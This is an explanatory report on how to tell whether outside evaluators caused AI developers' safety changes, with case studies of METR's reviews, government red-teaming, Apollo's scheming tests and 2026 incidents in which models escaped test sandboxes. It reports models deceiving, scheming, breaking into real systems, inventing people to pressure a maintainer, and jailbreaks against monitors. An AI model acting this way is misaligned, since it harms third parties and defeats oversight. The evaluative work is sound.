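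METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded by having o3 insert errors into biology protocols and adding these protocols to the training data. This is fairly good evidence that METR contributed to the change, because it closely matches the request, although somebody at OpenAI may have had the same idea independently. OpenAI also fixed problems in an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

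OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after the hostile training, and OpenAI released the weights in August 2025. The review could still have been useful, because better tests can give people more reason to believe a conclusion even when they don't change it. But the log records changes to how OpenAI measured the model and none to the model the public received, so it doesn't show that the reviewers made gpt-oss safer.

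### One recommendation, two verdicts

OpenAI told METR that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. The difference seems to come from one urgent item.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High, and for a justification of those criteria and of including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA measured that its other tests did not. It said it decides whether a model counts as High through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other considerations. METR raised the issue again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", set in advance, for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

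METR classified this item as partly addressed and left it out of its total of 8. OpenAI counted it as implemented, writing in the model card that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". Adding the item to METR's total gives 9, which matches OpenAI's count. Neither organisation says that this item accounts for the difference, but no other explanation seems likely.

A disagreement over one item in 17 moves the rate from 47% to 53%, and giving half credit for partial work would make it 50%. None of these figures reflects how much the item matters. The exercise was meant to establish whether gpt-oss could cross a threshold, and outsiders still cannot check where that threshold is. OpenAI asked METR to assess whether its justifications for the thresholds were clear and whether the tests behind them had drawn out the model's abilities properly, but not whether the justifications were valid.

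The share of the six urgent recommendations counted as addressed depends on how strict the counter is. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six (100%). Its stricter classification gives five out of six (83%). One of those five was a request for graphs showing how scores on the biology and hacking tests improve when the model gets more time or attempts. METR notes that OpenAI provided these for one test, while OpenAI claims in its appendix to have provided them for both fields. Someone who required the full request to be met would count that response as partial too, which gives four out of six (67%).

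OpenAI also lists as implemented that it "explicitly retained" ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, which was hardly a change. The recommendations it rejected include one to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI therefore recorded its decision to keep using an existing test as both an acceptance and a refusal. It did make real but modest changes by editing the text and rerunning o3 on the test.

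### Requests outside the scope

OpenAI set guidelines in advance for what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, concern additional tests or better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR made one low-priority suggestion of that kind, which OpenAI did not adopt.

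Such limits make sense because a company close to a launch can use specific, feasible advice, and reviewers with a narrow brief are less likely to waste their limited time. But the limits also make the adoption rate look better than it otherwise would. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and published the result for others to build on.

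Suppose the reviewers had been free to ask for anything and had also made eight larger requests, such as postponing the launch or letting an outside team repeat the attack. If OpenAI had refused all eight, its adoption rate would have fallen from 50% to 37%, even though it had done nothing differently. Two developers with the same rate may therefore have differed greatly in their willingness to listen. Comparing them would require knowing what each allowed its reviewers to ask for.

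### Work that was already under way

The gpt-oss log has no column for changes that OpenAI had already scheduled.

OpenAI lists TroubleshootingBench, a new biology test, as part of its response to the request for checks on ProtocolQA. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used in the laboratory and composed three questions about each, introducing a realistic error every time. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test so that OpenAI had human scores for comparison. That is a lot to organise in response to advice that was supposed to take no more than 14 business days to carry out, so OpenAI may well have started before it heard from the reviewers. When METR describes how OpenAI met the same request, it mentions the repaired version of ProtocolQA and the reruns but doesn't claim that the request led to the new test.

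If OpenAI had begun the work earlier, the reviewers could still have contributed, for example by persuading it to finish in time for the release or to give the results more weight. But that would be a smaller contribution than a casual reader would infer from the list, which is that the reviewers asked for a new test and OpenAI built one.

Developers could, with little effort, make it much clearer whether a recommendation led to a change. Before reading the recommendations, the safety team could give someone outside the company a dated list of the tests and fixes it already planned. Any recommendation it later adopted that wasn't on the list may well have influenced the team. The list wouldn't show what the team would have thought of later on its own, but it would prevent recommendations from being credited for changes already planned.

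### The missing comparison

Another way to find out what a review changed is to compare the document the reviewers received with the one the developer published. METR had both OpenAI's early draft and the published paper, and its account of the review originally included differences between them in a passage about the disputed recommendation on thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the removal in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed.

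The request is understandable, since people write drafts more freely when they don't expect to be quoted. But it deprived outsiders of the best before-and-after evidence in the case, on the one item where OpenAI and METR disagreed about what had happened. Readers can see that the published paper lacks the criteria METR wanted, but they can't tell whether OpenAI had added an explanation since the draft, removed something or left the text unchanged.

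Published reasons for refusals are also incomplete. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations and published explanations for the three urgent ones it declined. One of these was to score every test by the model's best result over several attempts, a more demanding method. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from a full rerun, which another expert could dispute. The model card omits both the 8 other recommendations that OpenAI didn't act on and the reasons for those decisions. METR says OpenAI privately gave it reasons for each of its recommendations that the company declined.

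Even so, OpenAI published more here than developers usually do. The flaws are visible because it published the log, and a company that only thanked its reviewers in one sentence would have avoided all of these criticisms.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic instead writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR reviews the argument. Anthropic released the first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts that Anthropic had shared. The published documents are therefore a poor record of METR's influence, because anything Anthropic fixed in response to comments on a draft was fixed before publication.

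In 2026 METR started to publish its reviews in pairs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February, and a companion review assessed a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Both include an appendix on the differences between the two reviews (METR, 2026), so outsiders can see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised the text. The gpt-oss review lacks this kind of evidence because OpenAI's draft was confidential.

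The most revealing pair concerns the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The section covers the risk that a model could take over research and development, in AI or another dangerous field, and speed it up so much that no one could manage the consequences. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

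METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence:

- The most reassuring answer an employee could choose was that the chance was below 50%. Even a unanimous survey would have been compatible with a risk anywhere between zero and one half.
- Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and did not do the same for the people who had given the answer it hoped for. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
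- The survey's title and wording told employees that it would help decide whether to rule out a higher level of danger, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- METR's earlier experiments with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation. METR also objected that a model that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results could speed up AI research enormously, even if humans still chose the direction of the research.

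Despite its criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. A record of the verdict alone would therefore omit METR's finding that the report did not support its conclusion, along with most of the review's other content. The agreement probably also reduced METR's leverage, since a company has less reason to redo a survey when its critic accepts the conclusion.

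METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. The original review assessed the report as it then stood, and the updated review took account of edits METR expected Anthropic to make. The original lists nine objections, five significant and four minor. The updated version lists seven, which gives an adoption rate of 22% (two of nine), though most of the nine were criticisms of work already done rather than requests.

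METR expected to make two edits, both to correct wording. The smaller one was to add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements in the key question, because leaving it out slightly overstated what employees had ruled out. The larger one concerned the claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees it had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the report should say that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

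The change is small, but the case for crediting METR with it is strong. Anthropic had already published the inaccurate sentence, so it is harder to argue that an internal check was about to catch it. METR learned of the missing answer only because it had more access than the public, and the expected edit matched its objection exactly. The gpt-oss changes were more substantial, but it is less clear who caused them.

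The updated review calls for caution, and METR itself tells readers to use the original. METR raised its rating of how well Anthropic had presented the evidence on the assumption that Anthropic would make the edits, and promised another update if the public version differed materially. The summary of the updated review therefore reports no issues with the presentation, and readers have to turn to a footnote and an appendix to learn about the employee who never directly answered.

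An edit could not meet the larger objections. METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "less than 1%", question more people, report how long each had used the model and use neutral wording. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency or research spending. These recommendations have to be judged over a longer period. In May 2026, when METR published, their adoption rate would have been zero simply because Anthropic had not yet run another survey.

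One later change to Anthropic's safety policy does bear on METR's objection to the logic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. The timing is consistent with METR having persuaded Anthropic to rethink what it was trying to rule out. It fits at least one other explanation equally well, which is that Anthropic's models were improving fast and the company needed a new threshold regardless of what METR had written. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing when Anthropic began redrafting and what its staff said about the reasons.

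The disagreement shifted from the evidence to the finding when METR next reviewed the subject, with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement doesn't fit naturally in a log of recommendations, because a developer can accept every suggestion about its surveys and still reject the reviewer's reading of the results.

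Developers can also influence reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a separate review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that METR made minor changes to its text after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. If a reviewer drops a recommendation because the developer objects to a draft, the recommendation disappears from the log and the adoption rate goes up. A complete log would include withdrawn recommendations and the reason for each withdrawal.

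### Published responses under the Digital Services Act

European law already requires something close to a public recommendation log in another industry. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures for complying with the law and a timetable for them.

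The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. If it declines a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to deal with the breach. Article 42 requires it to publish both the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential material.

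If a rule like this had applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI would have had to publish reasons for all 11 of the recommendations it did not adopt, instead of three. It would also have had less control over the questions, because an auditor under the Act works from the obligations in the law, while OpenAI wrote the guidelines its reviewers used.

An adoption rate calculated from implementation reports would mostly measure promises, because a month after an audit a platform will often have had no time to carry out its plans. A researcher would have to check each recommendation in the next year's audit to see whether the platform had kept its promises. The rate would also exclude any improvement the auditor thought worthwhile but the law did not require.

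It would also be harder to credit the auditor. The European Commission can investigate a platform for the same failing and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When a platform follows a recommendation, the threat of a fine may have been enough by itself, and the auditor may only have pointed out where the platform risked one. OpenAI's reviewers could not rely on a similar threat, so if they got OpenAI to do something it had not already planned, they probably did it by persuasion. A platform's higher adoption rate would therefore not show that its auditor had more influence than METR.

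## Tracing single cases from finding to fix

A recommendation log can show that a developer made a change after a reviewer asked for it, but it rarely shows that the request was the reason. Process tracing, which Mayne and Befani wanted to bring into contribution analysis, investigates the reason one case at a time by looking for the evidence each rival explanation would have left. Evidence supports an explanation more strongly the more surprising it would be if that explanation were false.

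In the earlier example, a developer retrained its filter after an evaluator's report of 3 March. The cause could have been the report, an existing internal plan, a user's complaint about the same flaw, or routine monthly retraining. A manager's public thanks to the evaluator would fit all of these, because companies thank their testers as a courtesy. But if an engineer's note of 4 March opened a new task, cited the report and mentioned no earlier plan, it would be very hard to explain unless the report had mattered.

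### Four tests and some arithmetic

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by whether an explanation needs it to survive and whether it is enough to confirm the explanation. This gives four tests:

- Straw-in-the-wind evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The manager's thanks make it slightly more likely that the report caused the retraining, and silence would make it slightly less likely.
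- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. If the report caused the retraining, someone involved in the decision must have known of the report beforehand. If nobody did, the explanation is dead. If somebody did, it survives, but so do its rivals.
- Smoking-gun evidence is sufficient but not necessary. The name, as BetterEvaluation explains, comes from finding a murder suspect with a recently fired gun. The engineer's note is evidence of this kind. Many engineers don't write such notes, so its absence would weaken the explanation without eliminating it.
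- Doubly decisive evidence is both, so it confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete record of who proposed the retraining, when and why might qualify. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluations rarely have anything this good.

Collier treats these as rules of thumb, since the same trace can be a straw to one analyst and a smoking gun to another who knows the case better. In a 2019 addendum he recommends combining them with Bayesian methods, which replace the yes-or-no categories with degrees:

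Probability afterwards = (prior × A) ÷ (prior × A + (1 − prior) × B)

The prior is the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the report caused the fix. A is the probability of finding the evidence if the report caused the fix, and B is the probability of finding it if the report did not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 0.5, A is 0.8 and B is 0.05. The result is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.025), or about 0.94. B has the largest effect on this result. If the same evidence would turn up 40% of the time even when the report had no effect, the result is only 0.67. With B at 0.05 again, a sceptic who starts with a prior of 0.2 still ends up at 0.80.

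The four tests are different combinations of A and B. The figures below are also illustrative and start from a prior of 0.5.

| Test | A | B | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

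Nobody knows B to two decimal places, so the result is less precise than it looks. The exercise is still useful because the analyst has to commit to an estimate of B, and a reader who disagrees can substitute a different one. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* presents a version of the method, tried on a health care campaign in Ghana, as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

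One easy mistake in this calculation is to forget a rival explanation. B has to cover every way the evidence could have arisen without the report, so leaving out the monthly retraining schedule makes B too small. Another is to count the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one in the first example would raise the probability from 0.5 to above 0.99, but a press release and a news story copied from it count as only one piece.

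The third is to treat the lack of a published account of a fix as strong evidence that the developer made none. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* gives the example of feeling in a pocket for change and finding none, which is good evidence that the pocket is empty because the hand would have found any coins. A missing account is very little evidence that there was no fix, because developers make many fixes without publishing anything.

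### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two new flaws CAISI found. In certain circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

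The main rival explanation is that OpenAI's own staff were about to fix the flaws anyway. Suppose they would have done so within the next three months, with each of about 60 working days equally likely. The chance of a fix on the first working day after CAISI's report is then about 0.017. If the report caused the fix, the chance of a one-day response to a serious flaw might be 0.5. With these invented figures, a prior probability of 0.5 that the report caused the fix rises to 0.97, so the timing is close to a smoking gun.

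Denying CAISI credit for the repair would require a fairly contrived story in which OpenAI already knew about the flaws, left them in a product people were using, and happened to have the repair ready when CAISI got in touch.

It is less clear whether anyone else would soon have found the flaws. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers, because other protections in the product seemed to block them. It changed its mind after combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent, which required people who understood both conventional hacking and AI. An OpenAI engineer who noticed one of the flaws could easily have made the same initial judgement and moved on. That suggests the fix might have come much later without CAISI, but the inference rests on what a hypothetical engineer would have done. The one-day figure also comes from OpenAI, which had an incentive to publicise a quick repair.

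The UK AISI's work at OpenAI is harder to trace because it was continuous. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. AISI had access to unreleased prototypes and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so the testers could continue.

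AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the models that screen for prohibited content. In one case, AISI identified a set of universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many harmful requests) against the monitoring system, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve that system. In another, OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

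Repeated testing allows a hoop test that a single examination does not. If OpenAI fixed what AISI reported, AISI should have found later versions harder to break. According to OpenAI, AISI did. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

But the safeguards would also have become harder to break if most of the fixes had come from other people's findings. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other or overlapping campaigns, and several more outside partners. AISI has a strong claim to particular repairs, such as the changed settings, because each one matches what it reported. Its claim to the overall improvement is much weaker, because OpenAI doesn't say how much each group contributed. Some of the repairs may also have protected the public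 less than they seem to, since a real attacker couldn't have seen the monitors' reasoning and could have been banned.

Anthropic published its account on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the two bodies tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They found one universal jailbreak that evaded the usual detection methods. Anthropic says this prompted it to restructure the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of fixing only that flaw.

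A redesigned safeguard is a bigger change than anything in the gpt-oss log, but Anthropic gives it only one sentence. That sentence doesn't give a date, name the institute that made the discovery, describe the old or new design, or report whether the testers retried the same class of attack and failed. Anthropic could easily have written the same sentence if its engineers had already wanted to rebuild the system and the jailbreak had merely settled the argument.

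If, for illustration, A is 0.9 and B is 0.3, the sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. A dated design document would shift the probability far more.

Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report flaws and bring in many reports, so it could have learned of a similar jailbreak that way. One item on its list was another universal jailbreak, produced by an automated system the testers had built. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the list.

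### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved partway through training. Apollo gave the model goals and put it in staged situations where deceiving people would help it achieve them. The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version in May. This sequence of events does not by itself show that Apollo stopped a dangerous release.

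Anthropic's system card for the model supports a different account. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had observed in the same snapshot. It attributed most of the behaviour to a severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. In Anthropic's simulations, early versions would help plan terrorist attacks or shop for illegal drugs if the system prompt told them to.

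While investigating, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and they restored it. But Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and says the fix took several changes to its training methods.

The range of misbehaviour Anthropic describes suggests that it found the problem independently. Apollo's summary covers deception and sabotage, while Anthropic's examples include drugs, explosives, stolen identities and sham medical products. A company that had learned of the problem only from Apollo would be less likely to have such varied examples, although it could have searched for more after Apollo reported the problem. Apollo also could not have identified the missing dataset, because it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model.

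Knowing when Anthropic first noticed the problem, when Apollo reported and when staff restored the data would settle the matter, but the system card doesn't give these dates. A fake document that the snapshot wrote during Apollo's tests is dated 29 April 2025. Apollo gives its scenarios believable dates, so the tests probably took place only a few weeks before the release, though this is weak evidence.

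The main repair therefore looks overdetermined. Anthropic would almost certainly have retrained a model that helped plan terrorist attacks even without Apollo, and Apollo's warning would probably have been enough to make Anthropic investigate if there had been no internal findings. A and B are both close to 1, so the probability of the repair hardly changes, and simple subtraction gives Apollo little or no credit for it. Anthropic never released the snapshot, but that doesn't help settle the question, because the company was still training the model and would have released a later version whether or not it listened to Apollo.

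Rival explanations can both be true, as Collier acknowledges in his addendum, crediting Sherry Zaks with the point. Anthropic may have known about the problem and still taken it more seriously because an outsider was alarmed. In an appendix to its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) says that its early alignment evaluations mainly influenced high-level training decisions, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness and how much to emphasise system prompts. An outside warning could plausibly have influenced decisions like those, but no published evidence shows that it did.

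Apollo's later results complicate Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic released the model without rerunning Apollo's tests, and said that similar scenarios of its own led it to expect behaviour roughly in line with other deployed models. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the snapshot with the released version:

| How strongly the prompt pushed the goal | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened | Overall rate of scheming |
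|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly, or with no goal at all | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |
| Strongly ("nothing else matters") | 4 | 3 | No significant change |

Correcting the model's excessive obedience to the system prompt helped only when the prompt was mildly worded. If that obedience had caused most of the behaviour, the correction should have helped most when the prompt was strongly worded. The explanation could still be right. A prompt to pursue renewable energy at all costs is not openly harmful, so the restored dataset may not have covered anything like it, and Apollo itself finds results in the strongly worded setting hard to interpret. But the evidence fits at least as well with Apollo having found something that Anthropic had not fully understood. Even in the milder setting, the released model schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

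So the part of the problem that Anthropic fixed was probably the part it had found itself, and the part more distinctive to Apollo's tests mostly remained. The improvement in the milder setting looks real, because Anthropic could hardly have trained the model to pass tests whose full details Apollo had not shared.

Apollo has since called its recommendation "soft" and said it was still unsure whether it had been too cautious, given how little it knew about the model's training and the planned deployment safeguards. It would now rather have recommended finding the origin of the behaviour and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did more safety training, so a recommendation log would probably list this as adopted advice, but tracing the case shows that such an entry would mean little.

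### When the test itself went wrong

In the summer of 2026, developers changed their procedures because AI models had broken into or interfered with real systems on the internet during outside testing of their hacking ability. The order of events matters for deciding who caused which change.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
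| 23 July | Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests and stopped them the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three incidents in tests involving Irregular, a commercial evaluator |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 28 July | AISI's security team detected unusual data leaving one of its test systems |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website |
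| 3 August | AISI told OpenAI about its incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic published a list of changes |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. The models then broke into three organisations' real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, some months old. That search missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

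AISI connected its agents to the internet to see what they could do under realistic conditions. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

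Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response, which included a pause in outside hacking tests of unreleased models, a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, and stronger isolation for internal tests. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it approves and supervises outside tests, but this is so far only a plan.

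A simple hoop test, that a cause must come before its effect, rules out a good part of Anthropic's list. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a company-wide security drive. Neither can be a response to incidents it discovered in July, even though both appear in the same announcement.

The new rules for testers, by contrast, closely match the failures. Irregular's machines were online when they should not have been, and testers must now check the isolation before every evaluation. The prompts had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, and testers must now phrase such limits as instructions instead of claims. Staff had mostly reviewed transcripts afterwards, and testers must now monitor each run live. Anthropic would have been very unlikely to come up with this particular set of rules in August without the incidents.

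Matching each rule to the incident that produced it is harder. Testers must now also confirm that a task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task tends to look for other routes. Models in Irregular's tests had been unable to reach their intended targets, and AISI had set up some runs so that the agent wrongly believed there was no legitimate solution. Either could have prompted the rule. Anthropic also says that OpenAI's disclosure was the reason it started looking and one reason for hardening its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which tests run.

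Irregular shouldn't get credit as an intermediary for these changes, even though its faulty test environment was one cause of them. Without Irregular, several of the new rules would probably have come later or not at all. But when an intermediary claims to have improved a developer's practice, it means that it examined something, found a problem and got the developer to act. Here, Anthropic's staff found the problem after a competitor's disclosure prompted them to look. Irregular does deserve credit for its later work, when it helped with the investigation, informed OpenAI and started on a paper about safer testing.

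AISI deserves more credit, though not for the failure. By its own account, it had not told the agents to stay within bounds online, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. But its security staff spotted the problem, contained it in about an hour and published the details. AISI also learned something important about the models, which had deceived real people without being told to, in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI describes this as exactly the sort of behaviour it exists to uncover, which is half right. It was running the tests to compare two simulated networks, and it uncovered the behaviour because the models deceived members of the public.

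An account of the benefit also has to subtract the danger that the testing created. Better-sealed test environments make the world safer than it was in July 2026, but not necessarily safer than it would have been without outside hacking tests. Fixes that developers made to their own systems are an exception. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found several faulty setups that models had exploited, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Those repairs are a gain, and they would probably have come later without the incidents.

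The aftermath may produce a change that is easier to credit to METR. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. By then, Anthropic had published the changes it was making on its own. If it later adopts a METR recommendation that isn't among them, readers will know that Anthropic hadn't already announced the change before METR began.

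### From single cases to rates

Even careful tracing of these cases can't show how often a finding leads to a fix. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for evaluators, says the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* likewise aims to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact, not to measure that impact.

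This problem is made worse because a finding that a developer ignores produces no repair to announce, which leaves an analyst with nothing to start from. Imagine two developers that each receive 100 findings from outside testers. One fixes 90 and the other fixes 10, and each publishes an account of its five best repairs. An analyst could trace all ten repairs, confirm that the testers caused every one, and still not know which developer ignores most of its findings. OpenAI says that "some" of AISI's reports led to each of three kinds of fix, which leaves open how many led to none.

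The remedy is to start from the findings. An intermediary could list everything it reported to a developer over a year, draw a random sample and trace each item forward, including those that went nowhere. Even a small sample would be informative, though it would leave the true rate of fixes uncertain. If all ten sampled findings led to fixes, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, since at that rate all ten would lead to fixes about one time in twenty. Ruling out rates below 90% by the same standard would take 29 sampled findings, all leading to fixes.

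## Testimony from developers, evaluators and staff

Often only the people involved know whether a developer had already planned a fix, or who persuaded it to make one. Asking them takes little effort and may be the only way to learn about a fix that left no public trace, but nearly all of them have a reason to prefer a particular answer.

An evaluator needs funders or clients, so it benefits from saying that its work changed a developer's safety practice. The developer also benefits from crediting outside testers, because doing so makes the company look well supervised. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of government testing, for instance, benefit both the companies and the testers, so the testers have little reason to correct any errors in them.

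The formula from process tracing applies to statements as well as documents. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that an evaluator caused a fix is 0.5. The evaluator would claim credit 90% of the time if it had caused the fix and 60% of the time if it hadn't, since people sincerely overrate their own part. Its claim then raises the probability only to 0.60. Suppose instead that the developer's head of safety admits that internal tests had missed the flaw and that her team had no plans to look again. That is embarrassing, so she might say it 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it weren't. Her admission raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91.

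It is hard to tell whether a speaker has an interest in overstating or understating an outsider's influence. A head of safety might exaggerate an outsider's finding to win a bigger budget, and an evaluator might play down its influence to avoid blame for a model that later causes harm. The speaker's knowledge also matters. An evaluator knows what it reported and when, but may not know why the company acted.

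### Outcome harvesting

Outcome harvesting turns such accounts into claims that other people can check. Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed it to evaluate campaign groups, research centres and similar organisations, whose results are hard to predict. The harvester, who runs the exercise, starts from changes that have already happened and works back to who contributed. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) divides the work into six steps.

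The harvester first agrees on a question with whoever will use the answer. A foundation might ask whether the evaluator it funds has changed how developers test for biological risk. Second, the harvester drafts a description of each change from reports and other documents. Third comes a long exchange with the organisation whose influence is in question, which corrects the drafts and adds changes that the documents omit. Each description has to state who changed what, when and where, and a separate statement has to explain what the organisation did to help bring it about. An entry for the gpt-oss review might read:

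- Outcome: Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had its model o3 insert errors into biology protocols and added them to the training data for its simulated attack.
- Contribution: METR had recommended training data that more closely resembled the ProtocolQA test.

Someone with the right knowledge could confirm or deny both statements. Nobody could do that for "METR strengthened OpenAI's risk assessment".

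In the fourth step, substantiation, the harvester sends each entry to people who know about the change but are independent of the organisation. They say whether they fully agree, partly agree or disagree with the description of the change and, separately, with the account of the contribution. An OpenAI engineer might confirm that the team added the data but deny that METR's advice was the reason. They can also add comments, which show whether a witness who disagrees thinks the entry is false or just incomplete. In the last two steps, the harvester looks for patterns across the entries and discusses with the users what to do about them.

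The more recent *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about witnesses. It advises approaching two or three people per outcome, because only one or two may answer. It warns that documents can often establish that a change happened, but seldom that the organisation contributed to it. If the aim is to judge the organisation, the harvester should not let the organisation rewrite an entry after a witness has objected.

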